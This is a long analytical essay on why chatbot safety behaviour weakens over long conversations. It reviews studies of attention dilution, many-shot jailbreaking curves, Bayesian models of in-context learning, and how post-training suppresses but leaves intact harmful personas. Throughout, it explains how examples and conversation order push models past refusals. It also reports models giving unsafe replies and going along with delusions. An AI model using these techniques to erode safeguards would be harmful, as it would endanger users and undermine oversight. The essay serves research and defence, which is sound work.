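One is how little attention the last layer of the model pays to the original prompt. Another is entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next and high when many tokens seem about equally likely, and the index counts both extremes as signs of trouble. The remaining signal, called embedding drift, is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. After scaling each signal to lie between 0 and 1, the researchers add them up:

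$$FI = 0.40\,\phi_{\text{attention}} + 0.35\,\phi_{\text{entropy}} + 0.25\,\phi_{\text{drift}}.$$

Marwah and colleagues computed the index for 27,405 passages that OPT-2.7B, a small model, wrote in answer to questions from three standard datasets. A passage that had become badly repetitive scored higher than one that had not about 98% of the time.

Repetition is a real failure, but it has little to do with a chatbot naming a drug dose at turn 60. That reply is usually fluent and on topic, and its competence makes it dangerous. The time scales also differ. The passages were at most 120 tokens long, about one paragraph, and the index rose sharply within the first five tokens, so the same process is unlikely to explain a change that builds up over fifty replies.

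The attention signal, which matters most for the dilution explanation, performed worst. Used alone, it ranked the repetitive passage higher only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Marwah and colleagues still gave it the largest weight because they thought it reflects instruction following most directly. Entropy alone reached 95%, but repetitive text tends to have low entropy, so this signal comes close to measuring the outcome it predicts.

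The researchers also tested the effect of length by adding neutral filler while keeping the question and the evidence the same. The prompt received almost no attention in a context of 1,446 tokens and considerably more in one of 192 tokens, which fits dilution. But when they held the length fixed and moved the evidence, evidence at the front got five to ten times as much attention as evidence in the middle or at the end. A system prompt also sits at the front, so coming early in the context apparently does not greatly reduce the attention it receives.

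The only result involving refusals was the opposite of safety erosion. Llama-2-13B-Chat collapsed into stock refusals, which Marwah and colleagues call "safety fatigue". They describe "fatigue" as an analogy and warn against reading the index as a general safety indicator. The warning is right, because the index mainly detects text that has begun to loop.

In *Chatsparent*, an earlier demonstration, Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), some of the same researchers, tried to reverse the supposed fatigue by putting the original prompt back into the context partway through an answer. The average index fell from 0.36 to 0.32 on the one question they tried. Because the index counts attention to the prompt, putting the prompt back should lower it even if the answer gets no better.

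### Length with nothing to argue about

Padding a context with irrelevant text is the most direct test of whether length alone weakens safety behaviour. Hadeliya and colleagues tested this in December 2025 and found that the effect on refusals of harmful tasks varied by model. Refusals rose in GPT-4.1-nano, fell in Grok 4 Fast and stayed high in GPT-5. In DeepSeek-V3.1, they dipped slightly and then jumped as the context approached the model's limit.

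Of the four models, only Grok 4 Fast looks like a tired guard. Its refusal rate fell, but the paper gives two different sizes for the fall, so only the direction is safe to use. Even the direction is weak evidence about safety. The model's scores on both harmful and harmless tasks dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, so refusing less did not make it more useful for harmful tasks. Refusals and ability were also loosely connected in GPT-4.1-nano, which refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000 while its performance kept getting worse.

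GPT-5's steady refusals are the best evidence that a long context need not weaken safety behaviour, but its test was less demanding. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-5 only up to 150,000 tokens, and because of the cost they ran its harmless tasks with no more than 10,000 tokens. They therefore could not tell whether GPT-5 still worked normally at the lengths where it kept refusing.

The study also differs from a typical chat in where it placed the padding. It measured refusal rates with the harmful task before the padding, so the model had to look back past the padding to find its task, whereas in a conversation the harmful request usually comes last. Performance declined more slowly in both models tested with the padding before the task. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction as padding, somewhat worse with encyclopedia articles, worse again with random tokens, and worst with descriptions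 of other tasks, which suggests that competing instructions are harder to ignore than nonsense.

One finding fits the fatigue explanation better. Some models began a harmful task, used a tool or two, and only then refused. Hadeliya and colleagues report that these late refusals were a small part of the total but became relatively more common in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A model that takes longer to recognise harm resembles a person whose vigilance is slipping. However, the outside services that ran the models may also have applied their own safety filters, so some refusals may not have come from the models.

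Very long inputs can damage a model's performance, and the model may then refuse more or less often. Safety erosion in chats is a narrower problem that appears within a few replies, in models that can still do what the user asks. Random padding is also a poor substitute for a conversation in other ways, so a neutral conversation of the same length would be a better comparison.

### A formula for the tipping point

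Johnson and Huo (2025), physicists at George Washington University, tried to predict exactly when a model's output turns bad. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* derives a formula for a single basic attention head. The university's press office, in *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), explained the result as dilution, with the tipping point arriving when the AI's attention "has been stretched too thin". The later version of the theory suggests a different cause.

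In that version, set out by Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, good and bad content compete for the model's next sentence. Each piece of text is a list of numbers inside the model, and the dot product of two lists is large when they point in a similar direction. Let $B$ stand for typical good content, $D$ for typical bad content, and $P_1, P_2, \dots$ for the pieces of the conversation so far. When the conditions for a delayed change hold, the model produces $n^*$ pieces of good content before it turns to bad:

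$$n^* = \frac{\sum_i (P_i \cdot B - P_i \cdot D)\, e^{P_i \cdot B/T}}{(B \cdot D - B \cdot B)\, e^{B \cdot B/T}},$$

rounded up to a whole number. $T$ is a constant that depends on the model's design. The top of the fraction adds up how strongly the conversation so far favours good content over bad. The bottom is how far each new piece of good content pulls the model toward bad. If the bottom is negative, good content reinforces itself and the change may never come.

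Johnson and Huo illustrate this with made-up lists of two numbers: $B = (0.8, 0)$ for good content, $D = (0.9, 0.5)$ for bad content and $A = (0.4, -0.3)$ for a neutral question. The conversation runs A, C, C, A, where C is some other content. Each A favours good content by $A \cdot B - A \cdot D = 0.11$. If C is $(0.2, 0.2)$, each C favours bad content by 0.12. With $T = 1$, the formula then gives 0.14, so the output turns bad after one good piece. If C is $(-0.2, -0.2)$, each C favours good content by 0.12. The formula then gives 3.3, so the output turns bad after four good pieces.

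Both conversations have four pieces, so the difference comes entirely from what C contains. Length matters in the formula only because a longer conversation adds more terms, each of which can raise or lower the total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention weakens just because a conversation gets longer.

The formula's test results are less impressive than its publicity suggests. In six small models, it was right about whether the output would turn bad at once or later in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting "at once" would have been right in 13. Johnson and Huo later added a model with 12 billion parameters and reached 19 of 21, using three loaded questions such as "Are vaccines dangerous?". According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, their paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula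 matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) gives the score as 18 of 19, which matches the count if two borderline cases are left out.

A bigger limitation is that these tests used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are base models with no safety training, so their bad output doesn't show safety behaviour weakening. Johnson and Huo argue that the same competition continues inside trained chatbots, but their evidence for this is a broad resemblance between the formula and the results of outside tests of commercial products. They also accept that training could in principle move good and bad content far enough apart that a given prompt never makes the model's output turn bad.

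Europa Press reports that the team asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. The user's messages had the same wording and total length in both cases.

In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) looked directly for an effect of length in real conversations. They analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm, and estimated which factors were associated with a bad reply. The odds ratio, where 1 means no association, was 4.73 for the share of earlier content that was bad, 2.70 for a bad user message just before the reply, and 1.04 for the length of the conversation so far (plausible range 0.92 to 1.17). They conclude that this rules out fatigue from length.

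That conclusion is too strong. If length weakens a model a little, the model may give a few bad replies, which then lead to more. Much of the effect of length would then come through those earlier replies, so an analysis that holds earlier bad content constant would remove it. Moore and colleagues also controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour, but still found more replies that went along with a delusion when they added earlier messages. The data cover only 19 people, all of whom had reported harm, so length could still have a modest effect in ordinary use. The result does make it unlikely that length is the main cause, and suggests that the content of the earlier conversation is.

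### When a model sounds tired

Models can also write as though they were tired, which may be why the comparison seems natural. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to act as agents in simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering patients in an emergency department. The jobs then went wrong in stages, with technical faults, problems with the person being served, and trouble with staffing or queues. After each stage, the models filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Their average score rose from 29 out of 100 after the light problems to 66 after the heavy ones, and they also reported more negative feelings.

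The agents hardly mentioned strain outside the form that asked about it. Bai and colleagues found language about the agent's own strain in seven of 720 written responses, all of them private assessments rather than plans for action. If a hidden state of exhaustion had been building up, one would expect it to show in more places than the form.

A simpler explanation is that the models filled in the form as a person in that situation would. The story described a job that was getting harder, and pretraining data contains a lot of writing by overworked people. Bai and colleagues therefore treat the scores as reports prompted by their questions and make no claim about experience. The agents' behaviour doesn't look like exhaustion either. Their action plans involved help from a human in 10 of 120 cases under light problems and in all 120 under heavy ones, and involving a human is reasonable when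 the equipment has failed.

The same caution would apply to an agent that starts to hurry as it nears the end of its context. The limit is real, so hurrying can be sensible and need not be a sign of fatigue. The agent may also be continuing the text the way people write when a deadline is close. A developer could test whether the length of the context causes the hurrying by giving the agent a false limit. If the agent hurried as it neared the false limit, whatever the actual length of the context, that length could not be the reason.

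Imitated fatigue could still affect what a model does. A person who has been up all night is more likely to cut corners or give in to a pushy customer, and a model that has learned to imitate tired people may imitate those actions as well as their complaints. If so, describing the assistant as exhausted should weaken its safety behaviour about as much at turn 3 as at turn 60.

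## Does the model learn the new behaviour from the context?

According to the learning explanation, a long context changes safety behaviour the way a few examples teach a model a format. The evidence for this is strong when the context holds dozens of examples of one behaviour. It is weaker for ordinary conversations, where the main examples are the model's own earlier answers, some of which are refusals.

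### The many-shot curve

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how well chatbots' refusals held up as the context filled with examples of an assistant behaving badly. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0's refusals of harmful requests, but 256 examples consistently led to harmful answers. The paper also tested models with yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough for every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to answer as a person with the trait would.

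The change was less abrupt than these figures suggest. Counting harmful answers reveals nothing until such answers become fairly common, so Anil and colleagues also looked at the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, which they could measure even when it was tiny. As the number of examples $n$ grew, this probability followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K.$$

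The left side is an average over many questions. It is large when a harmful answer is very unlikely and zero when one is certain. $K$ is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. $C$ is the curve's height above $K$ after one example, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the curve falls.

Suppose that $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. The left side then halves each time the number of examples quadruples. For a single question, the probability of a harmful answer is about 1 in 22,000 after one example, 1 in 150 after four, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. The first few examples make a harmful answer far more likely, but someone who asked the question twenty times would probably see no difference.

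*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of curve for the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Anil and colleagues also found this pattern on harmless tasks such as trivia, logic and common-sense questions, where more examples made the correct answer more likely. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), therefore describes the effect on refusals as a special case of in-context learning.

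The harmless tasks are a problem for the fatigue explanation. A longer context made the models better at trivia, which one would not expect if it were overloading them. However, the similar curves are only modest evidence that the same mechanism is at work in both cases, because Anil and colleagues found two different mechanisms in a simplified transformer that both produce power laws.

The effect of model size also fits the learning explanation. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and larger models tend to be better at learning harmless tasks from examples. But in *Persistent Personas?*, larger models drifted less from their assigned characters. Drifting out of character is therefore probably a different process from learning from many examples, even though both happen in long contexts.

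### How small pieces of evidence produce a sudden switch

The power law describes the curve but doesn't explain why examples have this effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it were weighing whether the assistant in this text has a certain character, such as a psychopathic one (hypothesis $c$), or does not (hypothesis $c'$).

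Bayes' theorem says how the examples $x$ should change the odds between the two:

$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which are how probable $c$ is relative to $c'$ once the model has read the examples. The first term on the right is the prior odds, which hold before the model has read any. The last term is how much better $c$ predicts the examples than $c'$ does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

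$$\text{log posterior odds} = \text{log prior odds} + \text{evidence in the examples}.$$

If every example were equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. But the power law suggests that later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the $n$th example adds $An^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The total is then approximately

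$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} An^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is shorthand for $A/(1-\alpha)$. Writing $b$ for the log prior odds gives

$$\text{log posterior odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Finally, they assume that the model shows the behaviour with the same probability that it gives to $c$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha})}}.$$

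This last step produces the sudden switch. Adding one unit to the log odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on its starting value. A probability of 0.1% rises to only 0.3%, one of 50% rises to 73%, and one of 99% rises to 99.6%. As evidence accumulates steadily, the probability therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log posterior odds reach zero, which happens at

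$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose the prior odds of a behaviour are 1 to 1,000, so $b$ is about −6.9, and each example adds 0.2 to the log-odds. The switch then comes at around 35 examples, because 6.9 divided by 0.2 is 34.5. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, $b$ is about −13.8 and the switch comes at around 69 examples.

If the evidence instead grows with the square root of $N$, starting with 1 unit for the first example, the switch comes at about 48 examples in the first case and 191 in the second. The table shows the probability of the behaviour as $N$ increases.

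| Examples | Odds 1 to 1,000, steady evidence | Odds 1 to 1,000,000, steady evidence | Odds 1 to 1,000, square root | Odds 1 to 1,000,000, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| 20 | 5% | under 1% | 8% | under 1% |
| 40 | 75% | under 1% | 36% | under 1% |
| 80 | over 99% | 90% | 88% | under 1% |
| 160 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 24% |
| 320 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

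Making a behaviour a thousand times less likely at the start only doubles the number of examples needed if each example adds the same amount of evidence, and quadruples it if the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. A model could therefore pass every short safety test and still switch to the behaviour in a long enough context. If post-training only lowers the prior odds, it delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

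### How much does a good fit prove?

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of 1,000 statements. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model had to answer whether it would say each statement. The answer that matched the character was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the rest, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. The contexts held up to 128 examples.

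They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations to push them towards or away from the character. In their account, steering changes the prior odds, so the switch should happen after fewer or more examples while the curve keeps its basic shape. The measured curves moved as predicted. On data left out of the fitting, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour was 0.98, averaged over the five sets. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, in which the change began after only a few examples.

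These correlations are impressive, but the researchers did not test whether the formula can predict the effect of 100 examples from the effect of ten, which a developer would want to do. They predicted the model's behaviour at one steering strength from its behaviour at the others, using data from the full range of 0 to 128 examples. The formula also describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples, and the model may switch earlier or later than the average on any one sequence.

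Other formulas can fit such curves about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian formula with two power laws and a logistic curve on seven post-trained models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, with the Bayesian formula at 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

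The Bayesian formula predicted better than the others in one setting. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula's error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best. However, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian learners.

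Two findings also cast doubt on whether models follow Bayes' theorem closely. If the examples were independent, an ideal Bayesian learner comparing these two hypotheses would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first. Bigelow and colleagues had to add the discount $N^{-\alpha}$ because real models give later examples less weight. Falck and colleagues found that in-context learning violates a consistency condition that a Bayesian learner must meet (cited in Krishna Kumar, 2025, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*).

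On a rival account, the examples act as a small, temporary round of training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) takes this view, which fits the finding by Dherin and colleagues that reading a context is mathematically equivalent to slightly altering the weights. The two accounts may be compatible, since a process that works like training could still produce roughly the probabilities given by Bayes' theorem. The learning explanation does not depend on which account is right, because in both the model picks up the behaviour from the examples.

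### An arbitrary rule gives a similar curve

A model learning a rule that someone has just made up can show little change at first and then switch suddenly. A model that refuses through dozens of examples and then behaves like a psychopath follows the same pattern, so the sudden switch alone doesn't show that the examples exposed a disposition it already had.

Bigelow and colleagues showed this with sentences from financial news. The usual task is to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. In their version, each label stood for one of the others, so the model had to set aside the words' ordinary meanings. The model's behaviour again changed slowly at first and then switched, and the formula's predictions correlated with it at 0.96. The model needed substantially more examples than it had needed for the personas.

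Llama-3.1-8B presumably had no suppressed tendency to mislabel financial news. The shape of a many-shot curve therefore cannot show whether a hidden tendency has surfaced, because the formula gives the same kind of curve with or without one.

A behaviour might appear after five examples because it had high prior odds or because each example was strong evidence for it, and the number of examples doesn't show which. Besides its arbitrariness, the financial task also differed from the persona questions in having three possible answers and harder sentences.

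In Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly labelled 90.4% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative when given no examples. After only eight examples with the labels swapped, it labelled 47.4% correctly and followed the swapped rule on the other 52.6%. The model may have been halfway through switching to the swapped rule, but it would have scored about the same by guessing, and only tests with longer contexts can distinguish the two explanations.

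Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot override what labels mean relies mainly on a measure that would be zero however well a model learned the swapped rule. The measure counts answers that are correct under both the true and the swapped labels, and no answer can be both. The experiment also stopped at eight examples, so it does not conflict with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that the switch comes later.

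*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that models could learn flipped labels from examples, and that the learning curves had the same general shape across several architectures. Models with attention improved the most as examples were added. But some of the models that learned the flipped labels, such as Mamba, do not use attention, so thinning attention cannot be the general reason why models take up a new behaviour from a context.

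### Recognising a task and learning a new one

"Learning from examples" can mean recognising a familiar task or working out a new rule. If a context contains film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", a model that saw many such reviews in pretraining can recognise the task and apply what it already knows. If the context instead labels the reviews 0 and 1 without explanation, the model has to work out from the examples which number goes with which kind of review.

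Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these task recognition and task learning, and measured each. To measure recognition, they gave the examples random labels, so the model could still tell what kind of task it was but could learn nothing from how reviews and labels were paired. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

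Even models with 350 million parameters could recognise tasks. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model did about 10 percentage points better than guessing. Task recognition barely improved with larger models or more examples, but task learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct, meaningful ones.

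Later work suggests that recognition and learning depend on partly different components of a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified separate sets of attention heads for each. Disabling the recognition heads made the models unable to recognise the task, while disabling the learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label.

Recognition is much closer than learning to the disposition explanation. If examples of a callous assistant lead a model to recognise a kind of character from its pretraining data, the context has mostly selected behaviour the model could already produce. The context contributes much more when the model has to learn an unfamiliar pattern of behaviour from the examples.

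Adopting a persona looks more like recognition and following flipped labels looks more like learning, but the many-shot curve doesn't fit neatly into either. In Pan and colleagues' tests, recognition stopped improving after a few examples, whereas many-shot prompts kept making harmful answers more likely over hundreds. The model might have been learning something new, or it might have recognised the character early but needed many examples to overcome very low prior odds. Labelling film reviews is a poor guide here, because developers train models to avoid harmful answers but not to avoid labelling reviews.

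The two abilities may also overlap. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may handle arbitrary labels by mapping them onto concepts it already has, which would make learning an advanced form of recognition. The Bayesian account also implies this, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. A model can learn that "positive" now means "negative" only if it can already represent a rule that swaps labels.

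A model's general ability to follow swapped labels does not imply that it already had every behaviour it shows, such as a specific tendency to write as a psychopath. But a model can learn from the context to show a behaviour whose parts it had before the conversation began, so the learning and disposition explanations overlap.

### When the examples are the model's own answers

Most users never give a model 128 examples of bad behaviour. For in-context learning to explain weaker safety behaviour in an ordinary conversation, the model would have to learn from its own earlier replies, with one concession making the next more likely.

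Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with simple arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words that each stood for a number, and asked them at every turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones to control how many were wrong.

Even when every earlier answer was correct, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer context reduced accuracy on its own. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. Larger models were still affected by their own earlier errors, but models that reason at length before answering were not.

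This is some of the clearest evidence that length and earlier answers can both matter. It also gives the fatigue explanation some support, at least for a model's accuracy. But arithmetic mistakes differ importantly from unsafe answers, because developers train models to refuse after a conversation has gone wrong, while no one trained these models to resist bad arithmetic in their own earlier replies.

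Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of imitation in models doing tasks with many steps, such as finding a way through a maze. When a model wrote a given part of its reply, it attended more strongly to the same part of its earlier replies, as if they were a template. As the context got longer, attention to its own replies grew, while attention to input from the user's side stayed fairly stable.

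The models also did worse with more history. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight kinds of task with the whole history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. However, cutting the history removes old replies and also shortens the context, so these scores alone don't establish that imitation caused the difference. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides better evidence, because it removed the model's earlier replies but kept the user's messages. This partly restored performance in conversations about mathematics.

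A similar tendency exists within a single reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call it autoregressive consistency. "Autoregressive" means that a model writes each word by looking back at the words already there, and consistency is the tendency to carry on in the same direction. In the strict definition, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a point $t_c$ in the reply after which

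$$p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the reply so far and $y_{t+1}$ is the next token. In other words, once the reply is far enough along, the model is almost certain how it continues.

Lyu and colleagues measured a weaker form of this in the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer. In both kinds of reply, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off around 0.5. This is far from certainty but high for ordinary prose, where many words could usually come next. Because these were base models, the tendency comes from pretraining, and it sustains refusals as well as harmful answers.

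These measurements don't show that consistency carries over from one reply to the next, because the model could change course after a new user message. If it does carry over, each reply would be evidence of whether the assistant is one who concedes or refuses, and small differences in the first few replies could grow into large ones. This would fit the early failures and later refusals in Owiredu-Ashley's experiment, although weaker attacks could also explain the refusals.

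The decline that Salmani and Lewis measured fits the many-shot formula less well. With the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's log odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 2.4 units between the first reply and the sixth, but by only 0.8 over the next 45 replies. The formula can reproduce this only if $1-\alpha$ is about 0.12, which would mean that later turns have very little effect. It seems more likely that the average mixes conversations in which the model soon started giving unsafe replies with others in which it never did.

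### Refusals are examples too

If a model simply copied its earlier behaviour, a refusal would make the next refusal more likely and a helpful answer would make the next answer more likely. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a refusal in the conversation's history lowered later compliance with harmful requests, which fits the first half of this prediction. It also found that in conversations that ended in unsafe answers, the models' activations moved steadily away from those associated with refusing.

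That internal drift is useful because a developer might be able to detect it before the model gives an unsafe answer. But it is consistent with all three explanations, since a model would move away from refusal whether its control was weakening, it was learning to comply or its old tendencies were coming out.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found a more complicated pattern in nine commercial models. Jordan asked the models for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which one most deserved a certain accusation. Jordan made each request either on its own or after the model had refused a more extreme version.

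The earlier refusal made Claude Opus 5 much more likely to answer. It gave an opinion 65.8% of the time after refusing the extreme version, compared with 29.3% when the request came on its own. Three other Claude models also became more likely to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 became less likely to, with Gemini falling from 24.7% to 1.7%. The remaining two models showed no clear change.

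All nine models became less willing to give a negative opinion of an institution after answering a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution. The average drop was 17.8 percentage points. If the models were simply copying the example of answering that they had just set, they would have become more willing.

Jordan asked the models for mild opinions, so these figures are weak evidence of how they would handle requests for dangerous information. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that six of the models had refused in standard tests. Many of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply, and Claude Opus 5 became less willing, by 13.3 points.

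A defender of the learning explanation could reply that the models learned something more specific than "answer" or "refuse". A neutral factual answer is an example of a careful assistant sticking to facts, and such an assistant would avoid giving a damning opinion. This would also fit Dai and Patel's finding that extra harmless examples made two models comply less with harmful requests. Jordan similarly suggests that the effect of a refusal depends on how much the model said it was refusing, as when a model declines to rank every institution but hasn't yet declined to name one.

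This reply is plausible, but it makes the learning explanation harder to test. In a many-shot context, researchers decide in advance what the examples show and can count them. But a refusal in a conversation may be evidence of a strict assistant or of one that would comply with the next request. If researchers choose between these interpretations only after seeing the next answer, the explanation can fit any result.

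Early refusals may also matter less as a conversation continues. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) examined conversations in which the user later clarified what they wanted. By the end, the models' replies were about equally harmful whether or not the first reply had been a firm refusal. In a separate statistical analysis, however, safety in the first reply still predicted safety over the conversation. A refusal at turn 1 therefore seems to have some effect, but what the user says afterwards can outweigh it.

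## Does a long context bring out what pretraining left behind?

When a user talks a model into an answer it refused at turn 1, the model must already have been able to write that answer. The disposition explanation makes the stronger claim that the model also had a tendency, left over from pretraining, to write it.

Several findings support the idea that a long context brings out what pretraining left behind. Researchers have suppressed a behaviour with further training and then brought it back using only examples. The internal directions for traits such as cruelty form early in pretraining and still work after post-training. A few bad examples can also lead a model to misbehave in ways the examples never showed. These findings are fairly solid, but most of them show only that a model can still write a bad character, not that long conversations tend to bring one out.

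### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

Nobody knows exactly which behaviours pretraining gave a commercial chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether a context has revived a behaviour or taught it. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial text. Equal shares of the text came from five hidden Markov models, which are simple programs that write strings of symbols according to probabilistic rules. From this text, the small models learned five known behaviours, each a way of continuing a string. The researchers then trained them further on text from only one of the five programs, which suppressed the other four behaviours. They Then put examples from each program in the context to see whether the suppressed behaviours would return.

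Their formula separates two things that the further training might have changed. After $n$ examples from one source, the probability that the model continues the text correctly is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the prior probability of that source and $\rho^-$ is the prior probability of the alternatives. $P^+$, the per-example probability, is how likely a typical example would be if the model were certain of the source, and $P^-$ is how likely the same example would be under the alternatives. $K$ is how much each example counts.

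The prior affects how many examples the model needs, while $P^+$ sets the highest probability of a correct continuation it can reach. Suppose that $K = 1$, $P^+ = 0.8$, $P^- = 0.2$ and the prior is 1 in 1,000. The probability of a correct continuation is then about 20% with no examples, 50% after five and 80% after ten. If training cuts the prior to 1 in 1,000,000, the model needs five more examples to reach each of these levels, but it still gets to 80%. The model has forgotten most of what it knew only if training instead cuts $P^+$, for example to 0.3, in which case the probability never rises above 30%.

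A little further training on the favoured source changed the priors a lot but the per-example probabilities very little. The models could still produce the suppressed behaviours when given examples of them, though more training eventually weakened this ability too. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted, which is worrying because the largest had only 114 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has.

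The result was different with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here the preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the others. DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all five sources, and even lowered that of the favoured one, so it altered more than the prior. The formula's average error also rose from 0.028 after pretraining to 0.085 after DPO, and the rival formulas got worse by about as much. If a formula fits the curve poorly, its division of the curve into prior and knowledge is less meaningful.

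Arora and colleagues then compared the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the model before and after post-training. They filled both models' contexts with examples of harmful answers, or of answers that showed an undesirable personality trait. Post-training had lowered the prior of all these unsafe behaviours, but the posterior still rose to nearly its maximum as the examples accumulated. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that real post-training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge". They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for post-training, relative to pretraining, to change task knowledge.

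This is some of the best quantitative evidence for the disposition explanation. In the comparison, unsafe behaviour was more likely before post-training than after it, so post-training was suppressing something that already existed. The posterior's rise alone would not show this, since enough examples can also teach a model an arbitrary rule for labelling financial news. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and the Base version's performance deteriorated over long contexts. The true priors are also unknown, unlike in the artificial experiment. Arora and colleagues inferred them from curves that formulas without priors fit about as well.

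### How deep does post-training go?

Researchers can also look for suppressed characters inside a model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using 17 published checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when its text shows a trait and when it shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. Base models don't follow instructions well, so the researchers described a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, and had the model write what he would do if he found a neighbour's lost wallet.

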